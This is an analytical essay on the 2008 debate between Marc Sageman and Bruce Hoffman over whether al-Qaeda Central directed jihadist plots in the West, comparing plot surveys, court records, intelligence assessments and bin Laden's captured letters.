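Sageman argued that al-Qaeda Central had lost its training camps in Afghanistan, its ability to transfer money and many of its senior people. He said the much larger social movement that shared the group's aims was growing, largely because of the war in Iraq. He estimated that the generation of the 1990s had produced a few hundred terrorists and that the generation after the invasion had produced several thousand.

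Members of the new generation had difficulty reaching al-Qaeda because border controls were tighter and many had become wary of travelling. Sageman testified that some British radicals with family in Pakistan could still make contact in person. Other groups planned attacks in their own countries with their own money, and hoped that al-Qaeda would accept them afterwards. Sageman did not think this made them formidable, because they lacked training and he saw a marked decline in the quality of their operations.

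American intelligence agencies were reporting a revival of al-Qaeda Central, a view Sageman called alarmist. He accepted that the leaders had regrouped to some extent in Pakistan's tribal areas, that their propaganda had improved and that they were helping the Taliban in Afghanistan. But he saw only "limited consolidation", on a far smaller scale than in 2001. The organization had lost one military commander after another, and many of the people who led it in 2007 had been middle-ranking only a couple of years earlier. Younger jihadists were not joining to replace them.

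In Sageman's account, the movement became leaderless because governments had hunted al-Qaeda Central and denied it a sanctuary. The leadership could presumably recover if they eased off, and he recommended maintaining the pressure. The most important factual question was therefore whether al-Qaeda had already found a new sanctuary in Pakistan.

### Hoffman's evidence of central direction

Hoffman reviewed *Leaderless Jihad* in the May/June 2008 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, under the title "The Myth of Grass-Roots Terrorism". Despite the title, he called local groups a critical part of the global terrorist network. He argued that al-Qaeda both planned from the top down and encouraged others to act from the bottom up, and that Sageman had noticed only the second.

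Hoffman's first piece of evidence was a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative written judgement that American intelligence agencies produce. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the estimate's conclusions in *The Terrorist Threat to the US Homeland* (2007). The agencies judged that al-Qaeda would remain the most serious terrorist threat to the United States because its central leadership was still planning major attacks. Al-Qaeda had "protected or regenerated" its safe haven in Pakistan's tribal areas, its operational lieutenants and its top leaders, all of which it needed for such attacks.

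Mike McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence, repeated this assessment to the Senate in February 2008. In the *Annual Threat Assessment of the Director of National Intelligence* (McConnell, 2008), he called al-Qaeda's central leadership the "most dangerous component" of the threat. He added that new Western recruits had been arriving in the tribal areas since mid-2006, which directly conflicted with Sageman's view that hardly any Westerners could now make the journey.

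McConnell and Sageman also drew opposite conclusions from al-Qaeda's loss of many senior planners and its promotion of middle-ranking members. Sageman inferred that the organization was running out of experienced people, while McConnell inferred that it had skilled operatives in reserve and could replace the leaders it lost. Knowing who was promoted isn't enough to tell who was right, because that depends on how good the replacements were.

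Hoffman's third authority was Eliza Manningham-Buller, then head of MI5, the British security service. In November 2006 she said publicly that MI5 knew of nearly 30 plots, often linked to al-Qaeda in Pakistan, which was guiding and training "its largely British foot soldiers". Of the three, her evidence helped Hoffman's case most, because it concerned actual plots in a Western country and described what al-Qaeda had contributed to them.

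Hoffman argued that al-Qaeda had decided to recruit in Britain at least a decade earlier. By 1999 the British authorities believed that some 3,000 British Muslims had trained in al-Qaeda camps abroad and returned. Al-Qaeda members had established themselves in Muslim communities, where they could find recruits unknown to the police. If so, a group of friends who seemed to have radicalized on their own might have done so among people al-Qaeda had been cultivating for years.

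This is probably Hoffman's best argument, because it explains Sageman's observations without accepting his conclusion. But it does not show that al-Qaeda directed what the recruits did later. An organization can train thousands of people and then lose touch with most of them, particularly when it loses its camps. Sageman could also reply that the London bombers approached al-Qaeda, not the other way round. But once they had done so, they had a connection to its leadership.

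The official assessments were also more favourable to Sageman than Hoffman's review suggested. In the 2007 estimate, the agencies warned of a growing number of "self-generating cells" in Western countries. They said technology was helping small numbers of alienated people find each other and prepare attacks without "a centralized terrorist organization, training camp, or leader". Since 2001, the agencies had found only a handful of people in the United States with ties to al-Qaeda's senior leadership.

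McConnell, too, devoted a separate part of his testimony to "homegrown" extremists without operational direction from al-Qaeda. He said that bin Laden and al-Zawahiri could not run the organization from day to day because it was too dangerous for them, and that their new sanctuary was smaller and less secure than the old one. Hoffman cited McConnell's remark that members of al-Qaeda in Iraq had gone to set up cells in other countries, which Hoffman thought cast doubt on Sageman's theory. He did not mention that McConnell put their number at fewer than 100.

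### Errors of history and missing data

Hoffman also attacked the book's scholarship. Sageman had written that the Irish Republican Army began in a pub in Boston. Hoffman traced it instead to underground associations that formed in Ireland in the eighteenth century and spread to the United States in the nineteenth. Sageman's mistake was embarrassing, but little in his argument depended on it.

Sageman made a more damaging mistake when he cited the 1914 assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand as the work of anarchists with no central organization. Hoffman replied that the assassin, Gavrilo Princip, was not an anarchist. He belonged to Young Bosnia, which had connections to the Black Hand, a secret Serbian society that Serbian military intelligence aided and trained. Sageman had mistaken an attack with an organization behind it for a leaderless one, and Hoffman was accusing him of making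 the same mistake about jihadist plots.

Hoffman complained that Sageman dismissed most other research on terrorism as unscientific while ignoring the standard studies of covert networks. No one could check Sageman's data either. *Understanding Terror Networks* had an appendix with names and short biographies of its 172 subjects, but *Leaderless Jihad* had nothing similar for its 500.

Other reviewers also criticized Sageman's use of evidence. In *Leaderless Jihad*, a mostly favourable review, the American air force officer Arndt called the lack of detailed data disappointing and wished Sageman had matched the perpetrators' names to their attacks. The Middle East Quarterly's *Leaderless Jihad* (2009) criticized Sageman for departing from his own scientific standards, for example by drawing broad conclusions about terrorists' beliefs from several trials without showing that the trials were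 typical.

The missing appendix is more serious than the historical errors. Sageman's main claim was that plots with links to al-Qaeda were giving way to plots without them. To test it, readers would need to know which terrorists he had counted, when they had acted and what contact they had had with al-Qaeda. Sageman published a survey of plots in 2009, but readers in 2008 could not check the claim.

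### Who was right about the book

Sageman replied in the July/August issue of *Foreign Affairs*, and Hoffman responded in the same issue. Sageman accused Hoffman of "gross misrepresentation". Hoffman had written that, according to the book, al-Qaeda "has ceased to exist as either an organizational or an operational entity", and that Sageman considered local groups the entire threat to the United States.

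Sageman answered by quoting his own earlier statements that "Al Qaeda Central is of course not dead, but it is still contained operationally", and that its surviving leaders were undoubtedly still plotting and had the expertise to do harm. He had also recommended that the authorities eliminate them, or capture them and put them on trial. He said the new groups were the main threat, but not the only one.

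Hoffman said he was relieved that Sageman had finally recognized the danger from al-Qaeda's leadership, but he withdrew none of his criticism. He wrote that a book called *Leaderless Jihad* "would seem to explain itself", and pointed to its first paragraph, where Sageman had written that the threat "has evolved from a structured group of al Qaeda masterminds" into a multitude of informal local groups. Hoffman thought the rest of the book simply expanded on that claim.

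Sageman was right that Hoffman had misdescribed his position. Sageman never claimed that al-Qaeda had ceased to exist. Sunstein's review that October quotes the same sentence about al-Qaeda Central being "not dead", confirming that it was in the book. Hoffman had himself quoted Sageman's statement that al-Qaeda Central had "receded in importance", which implies that it still existed.

But Sageman's defence was selective as well. In his reply, he used an ellipsis to leave out the sentence that follows "contained operationally" in his book. In that sentence, which Sunstein quotes, Sageman wrote that al-Qaeda Central "does not have the means to exert command and control" over the wider movement, the claim Hoffman most wanted to dispute.

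Sageman was also less cautious elsewhere than in his reply, where he described the threat from the core group as "still substantial". In a newspaper article that June, *The old Al Qaeda has faded*, Sageman (2008) called bin Laden's organization "a fading force" and wrote that Western governments were fighting "the wrong foe". Hoffman had also found the phrase "neutralized operationally" in the book. The Hudson Institute's *How al-Qaeda Works*, looking back on the dispute, treats this as the main claim Hoffman objected to. "Neutralized" is much stronger than "contained", since a contained enemy may still be dangerous.

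Hoffman was therefore wrong that Sageman thought al-Qaeda no longer existed, but right that Sageman thought it no longer controlled the movement. If Hoffman had made only the second claim, the two men could have spent the exchange debating the evidence.

### Court records against intelligence summaries

The more useful part of the exchange was about what counts as evidence. Sageman accused Hoffman of relying on secondary sources and political statements, such as summaries of intelligence estimates and testimony to Congress. He preferred court documents because defendants can challenge the government's claims about them. He wrote that trial transcripts from eight countries, including Britain, Spain and the United States, showed that groups of friends did organize themselves and turn to terrorism.

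Hoffman replied that Sageman was being inconsistent. In the book Sageman had criticized scholars who relied on unverifiable anonymous tips from the intelligence community, yet in his letter he appealed to what he had "heard from law enforcement agencies around the world". Hoffman also argued that since the London bombings and the plot against transatlantic airliners that police foiled in August 2006, evidence had accumulated that al-Qaeda Central had directed these and other operations.

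Sageman had a good point about the summaries. The published version of the 2007 estimate has two pages of conclusions and almost none of the evidence behind them. According to an explanatory note, such assessments rest on incomplete and sometimes fragmentary information, and "are not a fact, proof, or knowledge". The agencies had reviewed their sources carefully, but a reader outside government could not repeat that review. Three officials who agree may also be relying on the same intelligence, so Hoffman's authorities were not necessarily independent.

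Court records have a different weakness, which is that they can omit a plot's foreign connections. A prosecutor must prove that the defendants planned an attack, but often does not need to prove who abroad encouraged them. A government may also keep what it knows about foreign contacts out of court to protect its sources. Because trials begin long after arrests, a researcher who relies on court records may miss a foreign connection that investigators have only just discovered, and so count a directed plot as an independent one.

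Something similar had already happened in Britain. Sciolino and Schmitt write that the London bombings and an earlier plot in 2004 at first seemed to support the homegrown theory, since most of those involved were British citizens of Pakistani descent. Evidence later emerged that some of them had trained in Pakistan, at camps with suspected links to al-Qaeda. The opposite happened in Spain. Several officials and experts claimed that al-Qaeda was behind the 2004 Madrid train bombings, which killed 191 people, but investigators found evidence that the bombers had motivated, trained and financed themselves.

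People could disagree about how to classify a plot even when they had all the facts. Samuel Rascoff, a former intelligence official with the New York police, said one could argue that the London bombings would not have happened without the ringleader's trip to Pakistan. One could equally argue that they would not have happened without his radicalization in northern England. Sageman's theory explains why such a man would want to go to Pakistan, while Hoffman's explains what he found there.

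### Common ground and the fight over budgets

*Smackdown! Sageman vs. Hoffman*, a post on the blog Jihadica, observed at the time that the two men agreed more than the newspapers suggested. Both accepted that some jihadist groups had no operational connection to al-Qaeda, and that al-Qaeda Central survived in Pakistan. Their recommendations also overlapped, and Sageman admitted in his reply that their practical advice was "not that far apart". Hoffman wanted governments to kill or capture al-Qaeda's leaders and to stop the recruitment of radicalized "bunches of guys", a phrase he borrowed from Sageman. Sageman wanted the leaders killed or put on trial and the local networks broken up.

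Sageman and Hoffman disagreed about how strong al-Qaeda Central was, whether it could direct attacks in the West, and what soldiers could achieve. Hoffman wanted the United States to concentrate on Afghanistan and Pakistan, where al-Qaeda had regrouped. Sageman wanted American troops out of Iraq as soon as possible because their presence inspired new terrorists, and he wanted to limit the military's role to denying terrorists a sanctuary. He thought the authorities should treat terrorists as ordinary criminals, arrest them quietly and stop holding press conferences to celebrate, because young men were joining the movement in search of glory.

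Sunstein noticed a difficulty in this position. By Sageman's own account, governments had weakened al-Qaeda Central by closing its camps and killing or capturing its members, and soldiers had done much of that work. The exception for sanctuaries could also be large. If Hoffman was right about Pakistan's tribal areas, al-Qaeda had a sanctuary there, and even Sageman's policy would have allowed military action against it.

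The United States was spending billions of dollars on counter-terrorism, and much of that money depended on which threat the government considered more serious. A new president was due to take office in January 2009. Sciolino and Schmitt explained that small groups of local plotters were mainly a matter for the police and the FBI, using informants and undercover work. A revived al-Qaeda in Pakistan would justify continued spending on the CIA, the State Department, the military and the investigators who traced terrorist money. A president who thought al-Qaeda's main organization was finished might also spend less overall. Peter Bergen, a journalist who sided with Hoffman, said that if the jihad was leaderless he could find something else to do.

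Agencies therefore had their own reasons to prefer one theory or the other. Steven Simon of the Council on Foreign Relations said that describing a programme in terms of terrorism was a good way to increase its budget. Sageman worked with a police department and Hoffman relied heavily on intelligence officials, so each man's theory suited the institutions he was closest to. This is a reason to be careful with assessments from agencies whose funding depended on the answer, though it does not make either theory false.

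In *The Future of Terrorism*, an article for the research arm of the US Justice Department, Picarelli suggested that if Hoffman was right, local police should concentrate on sharing intelligence and tracking people who had trained abroad. If Sageman was right, they should look for sources of radicalization in their own communities, including prisons. According to Picarelli, Hoffman believed that people radicalized in al-Qaeda's facilities and in lawless regions abroad. But Hoffman had also described al-Qaeda members recruiting inside British communities, so even if he was right, police would have had substantial work to do in their own communities.

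European investigators, who were uncovering a plot almost every week, tended to see little substance in the debate. France, Spain and Italy watched local groups and tracked suspects who travelled abroad. They gave the cases to special magistrates with access to secret intelligence, much of which could be used at trial. Baltasar Garzón, Spain's leading anti-terrorism magistrate, thought it was dangerous to choose between the theories. He said investigators had seen only scattered cells in the 1990s, and then al-Qaeda had appeared.

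Picarelli's example came from Minneapolis, where a group of young Somali-American men had disappeared. Relatives said they had left to join a suspected terrorist organization in Somalia, from which they might return on American passports. Tucker describes how the Somali group al-Shabab recruited such men through internet videos, secret meetings and networks of friends. Police who looked only for foreign operatives or only for self-organizing groups might have missed part of this recruitment.

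## Who directed the plots against the West

In 2008 neither Sageman nor Hoffman had published a list of plots that readers could use to check how many al-Qaeda Central had directed. Several counts published over the next three years covered many of the same plots but supported opposite conclusions. In one, al-Qaeda and its allies had no part in more than three quarters of recent plots, while in another, more than half of recent plots could be traced to Pakistan. Both figures are roughly right. They differ because they are based on different judgments about which plots were worth counting and what kind of contact makes a plot al-Qaeda's.

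### Sageman's survey of sixty plots

In *Confronting al-Qaeda*, his written testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Sageman (2009) presented a survey he had compiled while working at the US Secret Service and the New York Police Department. He used legal documents and trial transcripts, consulted police and intelligence agencies, and checked his data against classified information. Readers could not repeat the check against classified information, but he named the plots he attributed to al-Qaeda and its affiliates.

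The survey included only plots that threatened violence against people in North America, Australia or Western Europe. The plotters had to have done some of the planning there and taken concrete steps to carry out the plot. They also needed a link to al-Qaeda or an affiliate, though being inspired by them was enough. The terrorists had to have started the plot themselves, which ruled out police stings. Sageman counted failed plots as well as successful ones because he thought successful attacks alone would give a false idea of the threat.

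He left out lone attackers who had no contact with anyone else in the movement, in person or online. He argued that such people often act from delusion or mental disorder and not for political reasons. Excluding them worked against his own thesis. Their attacks are the clearest examples of attacks that nobody directed, so leaving them out made the movement look less leaderless than it was.

The survey contained 60 plots by 46 networks, from the first bombing of the World Trade Center in February 1993 to an arrest near Paris in December 2008. One of them, a 1996 bombing on the Paris Metro, was still unsolved, so Sageman classified the other 59. He concluded that al-Qaeda had directed and controlled 12 (20%) and that affiliated organizations had controlled 15 (25%). The remaining 32 (54%) were autonomous, meaning that the plotters acted on behalf of al-Qaeda or a similar organization but took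 no direction from it. When in doubt, he attributed the plot to an organization.

Eleven of the fifteen affiliate plots were the work of the GIA, an Algerian group that attacked France in 1994 and 1995 over Algeria's civil war. Without those eleven, autonomous plots would make up two thirds of the total. Al-Qaeda's own plots in the West began in late 1999, peaked in 2001 and then fell to about one a year.

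The figures for 2004 to 2008, the last five years of the survey, mattered most to the dispute with Hoffman. Sageman listed 6 al-Qaeda plots, 2 affiliate plots and 25 autonomous ones. He stated that 78% were autonomous, but 25 out of 33 is 76%. He seems to have divided by 32 to get that figure and by 33 to get the 18% he gave for al-Qaeda in the same testimony. The error is too small to affect his argument.

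A bigger problem is that his description of the 25 autonomous plots is inconsistent. He said the perpetrators had "no connections whatsoever" with any formal transnational terrorist organization. Later in the testimony, he said that four of them, lone plotters in Rotterdam, Nancy, Exeter and the Paris area, were directly linked over the internet to foreign organizations affiliated with al-Qaeda, though they had never met their contacts. Some of these may have been early remotely guided plots, or the men may only have exchanged messages with people they admired. If all four plots are attributed to the organizations, the autonomous share falls from 25 of 33 (76%) to 21 of 33 (64%), which is still a majority.

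### Why training is not control

Several Western intelligence chiefs had claimed that every significant plot led back to Pakistan's tribal areas. Sageman tested this by checking which networks had trained abroad. In 16 networks at least one member had trained with al-Qaeda, in 10 at least one had trained with an affiliate, and 20 had no training. He counted a network as trained even if its only trained member had taken a basic course and had no part in planning the attack. Over the whole period 57% of networks had some training, but in the last five years only about 40% did.

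More networks had trained with an organization than had taken orders from one, and Sageman warned against treating the two as the same. Before the American invasion of Afghanistan, al-Qaeda funded most of the training camps there, so almost any foreigner who went there to train would attend a camp that al-Qaeda funded. Ramzi Yousef, who built the bomb for the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center, had trained in such camps but never belonged to al-Qaeda. Other graduates were planning attacks in 2002 and 2003, when they no longer had any active link to the organization. After 2001 the word "camp" became misleading, because it might mean a rented compound, or a couple of tents where a private instructor taught a few paying students for between two days and three weeks.

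Sageman thought communication was better evidence of control than training. The men who planned to blow up transatlantic airliners in 2006 were in almost daily contact with al-Qaeda, but he found no sign of such contact in the 2004 plot that British police called Operation Crevice, or in the two plots against London's transport system in July 2005. He had classified those three as al-Qaeda plots because the perpetrators had allegedly trained with the organization, so he suspected that his count of 12 al-Qaeda plots was too high.

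He also found that al-Qaeda had paid at least some of the costs of 10 out of 45 networks, but of only 2 out of 29 in the last five years. By then most plotters raised their own funds. An organization that supplies neither regular orders nor money has much less control over its followers than al-Qaeda had over the hijackers of 11 September 2001.

The argument about training is convincing for the years before 2001, when thousands of men passed through the camps for many different reasons, but it is weaker for the later plots. If a man left Britain to fight in Afghanistan and came home a few months later to attack London, the people who trained him probably changed his plans.

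### Cruickshank's count of "serious" plots

Peter Bergen, who had sided with Hoffman in 2008, testified at the same hearing as Sageman. He called training in Pakistan's tribal areas the common link between al-Qaeda's successes and its near misses since 2001, according to the official record, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Confronting al-Qaeda* (2010). He cared less about the number of plots than about which ones had killed people or nearly done so.

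The journalist Paul Cruickshank used a similar idea to count plots. Circling the Lion's Den's *The Westerners who train for jihad in Pakistan* (2010) reported that his first edition covered 21 "serious" plots, and that in just over half, the plotters had trained with al-Qaeda and its allies in Pakistan or received direction from them. The second edition, the New America Foundation's *The Militant Pipeline* (July 2011), covered 32 serious plots between 2004 and 2011. Cruickshank found that 53% (17 plots) had "operational or training links" to established jihadist groups in Pakistan and 6% (2 plots) had such links to Yemen.

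Much of the contradiction between Cruickshank and Sageman disappears when their counts cover the same years. Cruickshank attributed seven plots between January 2009 and June 2011 to Pakistan and two to Yemen. That leaves ten Pakistani plots for 2004 to 2008, out of a total of at most 23. For those five years Sageman counted eight plots controlled by al-Qaeda or an affiliate, all with some connection to Pakistan. They therefore found almost the same number of plots connected to Pakistan. But Sageman's total was higher by at least ten, and nearly all of the extra plots must have been autonomous.

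Most of the remaining difference between Sageman's and Cruickshank's results comes from how they define a link. Cruickshank counted training as well as direction. Applying the same standard to Sageman's networks, using Sageman's own figures on training, gives a result close to Cruickshank's.

| Count | Period | What counts as a link | Linked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sageman | 2004–2008 | Control by al-Qaeda or an affiliate | 8 of 33 plots | 24% |
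| Sageman | 2004–2008 | Training with al-Qaeda or an affiliate | 12 of 28 networks | 43% |
| Cruickshank | 2004–2008 | Training or direction from Pakistan | 10 of at most 23 plots | At least 43% |
| Cruickshank | 2004–2011 | Training or direction from Pakistan | 17 of 32 plots | 53% |

Which list is more useful depends on what a government wants to know. A police force deciding how many investigators to hire should consider every plot, including the hopeless ones. Someone trying to prevent another attack on the scale of the 2005 London bombings has good reason to concentrate on the plots that came closest to killing many people.

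But analysts may call a plot serious partly because the plotters had trained abroad, which would make the finding that serious plots tend to have foreign links partly circular. The Norwegian researcher Petter Nesser, who kept a chronology of jihadist plots in Europe, sorted incidents by how well documented they were. He reported in *Toward an Increasingly Heterogeneous Threat* (2014) that the more serious plots were usually better documented. More documents also give researchers more chances to discover a foreign contact, so a poorly documented minor plot may look autonomous only because nobody investigated it for long.

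### "Homegrown" and "autonomous"

Much of the confusion came from the word "homegrown", which could describe people who grew up in the West or people who acted without help from abroad. Crone and Harrow (2010), in *Homegrown terrorism in the West, 1989-2008*, called the first "belonging" and the second "autonomy", and pointed out that a plot could have either without the other. The bombers who attacked London on 7 July 2005 belonged in Britain but had contacts with militant groups in Pakistan. Two Lebanese students who tried to bomb German trains in 2006 had arrived only a year earlier, but apparently acted on their own initiative.

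Crone and Harrow collected their own data on everyone known to have taken part in an Islamist plot or attack in the West from 1989 to 2008. Like Sageman, they found that autonomous terrorism had increased since 2003. But in the published version, *Homegrown terrorism in the West* (2011), they concluded that although people who belonged in the West were behind most plots, only a minority of those plots were strictly autonomous, and most still had some connection to militants abroad. Sageman had found that most plots over almost the same period were autonomous. The findings differ because he asked who controlled a plot, while Crone and Harrow used a much stricter test, asking whether the group had formed, trained and found its resources independently.

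Sageman mixed up the two meanings himself when he extended his survey in *Recent Trends in Global neo-Jihadi Terrorism in the West*. He counted 63 plots in the decade after 11 September 2001. He attributed 15 to al-Qaeda and 8 to its affiliates, and described the other 40 (63%) as inspired by al-Qaeda but without links to any organization. Yet he also wrote that 57 of the 63 were homegrown and had no link to an outside terrorist organization, which contradicts his attribution of 23 plots to such organizations. The 57 were plots by people who had become radical in the West, and in 17 of those plots they had gone on to find an organization abroad.

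The extended survey also included many people who acted alone, and they carried out 11 of the 16 inspired plots in its last four years. Sageman took this as strong support for the idea of a leaderless jihad, and it does show a change in who was attacking. But including these people makes the new percentage hard to compare with the old one. Without their 11 plots, inspired plots would be 29 out of 52, or 56%.

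Al-Qaeda Central also recovered, which Sageman had not expected. In October 2009 he told the senators that counter-terrorism was "on the brink of completely eliminating al Qaeda". His later survey lists six al-Qaeda plots between April 2009 and April 2011, as many as in the previous five years, though none killed anyone. Police had broken up two of them, in Manchester and New York, before he testified, but his data stopped at the end of 2008.

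New evidence could also change the category of an old plot. Sageman classified the 2004 Madrid train bombings as an inspired attack in both of his surveys, and the evidence available in 2008 supported him. Nesser notes that it took nearly six years to establish a link between the bombings and al-Qaeda, through a militant named Amer Azizi. Hoffman (2014), in *A First Draft of the History of America's Ongoing Wars on Terrorism*, went further and listed Madrid among the operations in which al-Qaeda's senior leaders appeared to have had "a direct hand". A link through one man is weaker than direction by the leadership. Crone and Harrow also put Madrid among the affiliated plots, but they described it as planned and prepared by people living in Spain. Moving Madrid out of the inspired category would lower that category's share of Sageman's plots for 2004 to 2008 only from 76% to 73%. But Madrid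 was the deadliest attack in either survey after 11 September 2001, and for years it had been the best example of what a group of friends could do by themselves.

### Operation Crevice

Percentages depend on how researchers classify individual plots, which can be difficult even with thousands of pages of testimony, as the British cases show. In *British Islamic extremist terrorism*, Herrington (2015) used court transcripts to study who radicalized, trained, financed and directed the plotters. He concluded that al-Qaeda directed all four major British plots between 2003 and 2006: Operation Crevice, the bombings of 7 July 2005, the failed bombings two weeks later and the airliner plot of 2006.

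Other researchers disagreed about how many of the plots al-Qaeda had directed. Mitchell Silber, the director of intelligence analysis at the New York Police Department, thought it had directed at least one. Raffaello Pantucci of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organization, counted three, based partly on decrypted files found in Germany.

Crevice is the hardest of the four to classify. Omar Khyam and his friends, from Crawley in southern England, had been sending money to fighters in Afghanistan and went to Pakistan in 2003 hoping to join them. Abdul Hadi al-Iraqi, a senior al-Qaeda commander, turned them down. According to Herrington, he told them that if they really wanted to do something, they should do it in Britain, and they began preparing when they got home. Silber, in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center based on his book *The Al Qaeda Factor*, quotes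 one of the conspirators giving a similar account, though he thinks al-Iraqi's deputy passed on the suggestion.

Sageman had also read the trial transcripts. In 2009 he wrote that the plotters had told al-Iraqi and the deputy about a plan of their own, and that al-Qaeda had passively agreed to it. In his later survey he wrote that al-Qaeda had encouraged the plotters to keep supplying the fighters in Afghanistan, but that they had decided to attack Britain instead. He still counted Crevice as one of al-Qaeda's fifteen plots.

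The testimony that Silber quotes fits Herrington's account better than Sageman's, although the witness was only repeating what someone had told Khyam. But a suggestion at one meeting does not amount to control. Herrington argues that a man in Luton, Mohammed Quyyam Khan, took charge of the group after it came home. His evidence is thin. Khan had paid for the group's training in Pakistan and had allegedly worked for al-Qaeda, and Herrington infers the rest partly from how quickly the security service MI5 discovered the plot. It seems fairest to say that al-Qaeda gave these men the idea, or at least approved of it, and that nobody has shown that it ran the plot.

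### Rashid Rauf and the volunteers

There is much stronger evidence that al-Qaeda directed the other three plots. In each case, young British residents went to Pakistan and met Rashid Rauf, a fugitive from Birmingham. He introduced them to Abu Ubaida al-Masri, al-Qaeda's chief of external operations, who arranged training for the leaders and persuaded them to attack Britain. Herrington found overwhelming evidence that Rauf and al-Masri then directed the plots from Pakistan by telephone and email. The leaders of the 7 July 2005 bombings and the failed 21 July bombings travelled to Pakistan and back on almost the same schedule. Bergen told the senators that Rauf emailed the airliner plotters about two weeks before their arrest, ordering them "to get a move on".

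Sageman later moved close to Hoffman's position on these three plots. In 2009 he had found no evidence of extensive communication between the 2005 bombers and al-Qaeda. Two years later he wrote that the leaders of all three plots had accepted al-Qaeda's command and control. He still insisted that these leaders had taken the initiative, because they had sought out al-Qaeda, which had merely used them.

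Silber's research supports him on this. Silber examined 16 of the most important plots against the West since 1993 to find out who had formed, inspired and trained each group and who had turned it towards violence. A member of al-Qaeda came to a Western town and sent recruits back to the organization in only one case, in Lackawanna, New York. Most of the other plotters had gone abroad on their own initiative, usually to fight in Afghanistan, and ended up with al-Qaeda more by chance than by design. Al-Qaeda then sent them back because a volunteer with a Western passport was more useful in London or New York than on a battlefield. Silber found this pattern in nine of the plots, including Operation Crevice and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

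The volunteers brought their own anger, friendships and willingness to die, much as Sageman's "bunch of guys" theory predicts. Al-Qaeda usually chose the target country, gave them technical training and told them to go home. It had nobody else to send, but most of the volunteers would probably have tried to fight in Afghanistan if al-Qaeda had not redirected them.

It also weakens what was probably Hoffman's best argument in 2008, that al-Qaeda had been cultivating recruits in Britain for years. Silber found preachers in Western cities who spread al-Qaeda's ideas, but their links to its leadership were weak. Sageman found no evidence that al-Qaeda had any infrastructure in the West. That may go too far, since according to Herrington, MI5 suspected Mohammed al-Ghabra, a man in Britain, of being a senior al-Qaeda operative who sent British Muslims to Pakistan. Still, helping people who already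 want to travel is different from cultivating recruits.

Rauf was a hub because volunteers who wanted to reach al-Qaeda depended on him, though he led neither the organization nor its external operations. Pakistan arrested him in August 2006 in connection with the airliner plot, and he escaped in December 2007. Sageman observes that al-Qaeda's operations in the West stopped during those sixteen months, except for one plot in Denmark. Rauf then became the intermediary for three more plots, in Manchester, New York and Oslo, which another article from the Combating Terrorism Center describes as separate but centrally directed. An American missile killed him in November 2008. His successor used one email address for all three plots, and Western agencies uncovered the plots.

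### After 2006

Herrington found no court-tested evidence that al-Qaeda took part in any of the four major British plots from 2007 to 2011. A doctor and a doctoral student attacked Glasgow Airport on their own in 2007, and a convert who tried to bomb a restaurant in Exeter the next year apparently also acted alone. The leaders of a Birmingham plot in 2011 had trained in Pakistan with a Kashmiri group. Police recorded two of them talking about meeting associates of al-Qaeda, but investigators thought they were mostly boasting. Herrington concluded that Hoffman's account was right for 2003 to 2006 and Sageman's for the years after that.

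Herrington's conclusion may be too simple. Herrington's table of major plots lists only cases in which the courts convicted the surviving plotters of conspiracy to murder or to cause explosions. It omits the 2009 Manchester plot, which Sageman counted as one of al-Qaeda's even though he had strong reason to minimize the group's role. So al-Qaeda was still trying to attack Britain three years after Herrington says it had stopped, although it had become much worse at it.

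Herrington thinks the American drone campaign in Pakistan best explains the change in Britain. Six strikes killed nine militants between 2003 and 2006, and more than 350 strikes since 2007 have killed about 2,000. The strikes surely hurt al-Qaeda later on, and one of its senior figures complained to bin Laden that drones were killing operatives faster than he could replace them. But the change was already visible in January 2007, when police broke up an independent plot to kidnap and kill a soldier. Rauf had then been in prison for about five months. His arrest fits the timing better than a drone campaign that had barely started, though a single independent plot is weak evidence.

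Cruickshank found that pressure in Pakistan had reduced but not eliminated al-Qaeda's ability to operate. He counted four serious plots with Pakistani links in 2010, the most in any year since 2004. He warned against reading too much into the yearly figures, because people often trained a year or more before attempting an attack.

### What bin Laden's papers show

American forces killed bin Laden on 2 May 2011 at his house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and took away thousands of items. Within days, an American intelligence official called the house an "active command and control center", according to the Long War Journal's *Bin Laden directed al Qaeda’s global operations from ‘command center’ in Pakistan*. The documents did not confirm this description. If they had, Hoffman would clearly have won the debate.

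However, *Letters from Abbottabad* (Lahoud, Caudill and colleagues, 2012), a Combating Terrorism Center analysis of the first documents to become public, found that bin Laden had little control over the groups that fought in al-Qaeda's name. The documents were 17 letters and drafts from September 2006 to April 2011. In them, he urged the groups to stop attacks that killed Muslim civilians and to concentrate on the United States, often to no effect. He considered the Iraqi affiliate's failures a burden. A strongly worded letter warned the Yemeni affiliate not to declare an Islamic state, and two of his lieutenants threatened the Pakistani Taliban with public measures unless it changed its behaviour.

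Al-Qaeda's leaders disagreed about how to treat groups that acted in its name without consulting it. Some wanted to distance themselves from these groups, while others thought that accepting them would help al-Qaeda grow. Bin Laden preferred to keep writing to them all, offering advice and urging restraint, without formally uniting with them. He declined to recognize the Somali group al-Shabab's pledge of loyalty to him because he thought the group governed badly and applied religious punishments too rigidly. He also feared that a formal merger would keep investment and foreign aid out of Somalia.

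These groups were not leaderless by Garfinkel's test, because they and bin Laden exchanged messages. But they ignored his instructions, so his command over them was mostly nominal.

Lahoud and colleagues cautioned that the government had released only a tiny part of what it captured, and that outsiders could not tell how representative it was. They could not establish that bin Laden's letters had reached the people he was writing to. The letters they analysed are also mostly about affiliates, not plots in the West, so they provide little evidence about who directed the London bombers. Bin Laden may well have been unable to control an Iraqi group with its own fighters and enemies while his lieutenants could still direct a few British volunteers who had come to Pakistan asking for help.

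By 2018, Daveed Gartenstein-Ross and a co-author had far more documents to work with, and they read the evidence differently. Their Hudson Institute article describes al-Qaeda as a coherent and centralized organization, though imperfectly centralized. Al-Qaeda's founding documents gave the leader almost unlimited authority over strategy but kept him out of daily operations. Bin Laden's former bodyguard called the principle "centralization of decision and decentralization of execution". Bin Laden decided whether to approve and fund a proposal, and his subordinates worked out how to carry it out.

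In the article's earliest example, from 1991, a Portuguese recruit proposed killing the former king of Afghanistan. He discussed the idea with bin Laden, then dealt mainly with one of his commanders, and concluded that bin Laden's approval hardly mattered. Gartenstein-Ross and his co-author think the recruit misunderstood the system, and that nobody could act in al-Qaeda's name without that approval.

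If they are right, Sageman's test of control was too strict. An organization that works this way may leave its operatives alone for months, so a lack of frequent messages does not show that a plot was independent. But the principle is hard to disprove, because almost any independent behaviour could pass for decentralized execution. It also does not fit the letters very well, because the affiliates were ignoring bin Laden on the choice of enemy and the killing of Muslims, strategic matters that the principle reserved for him.

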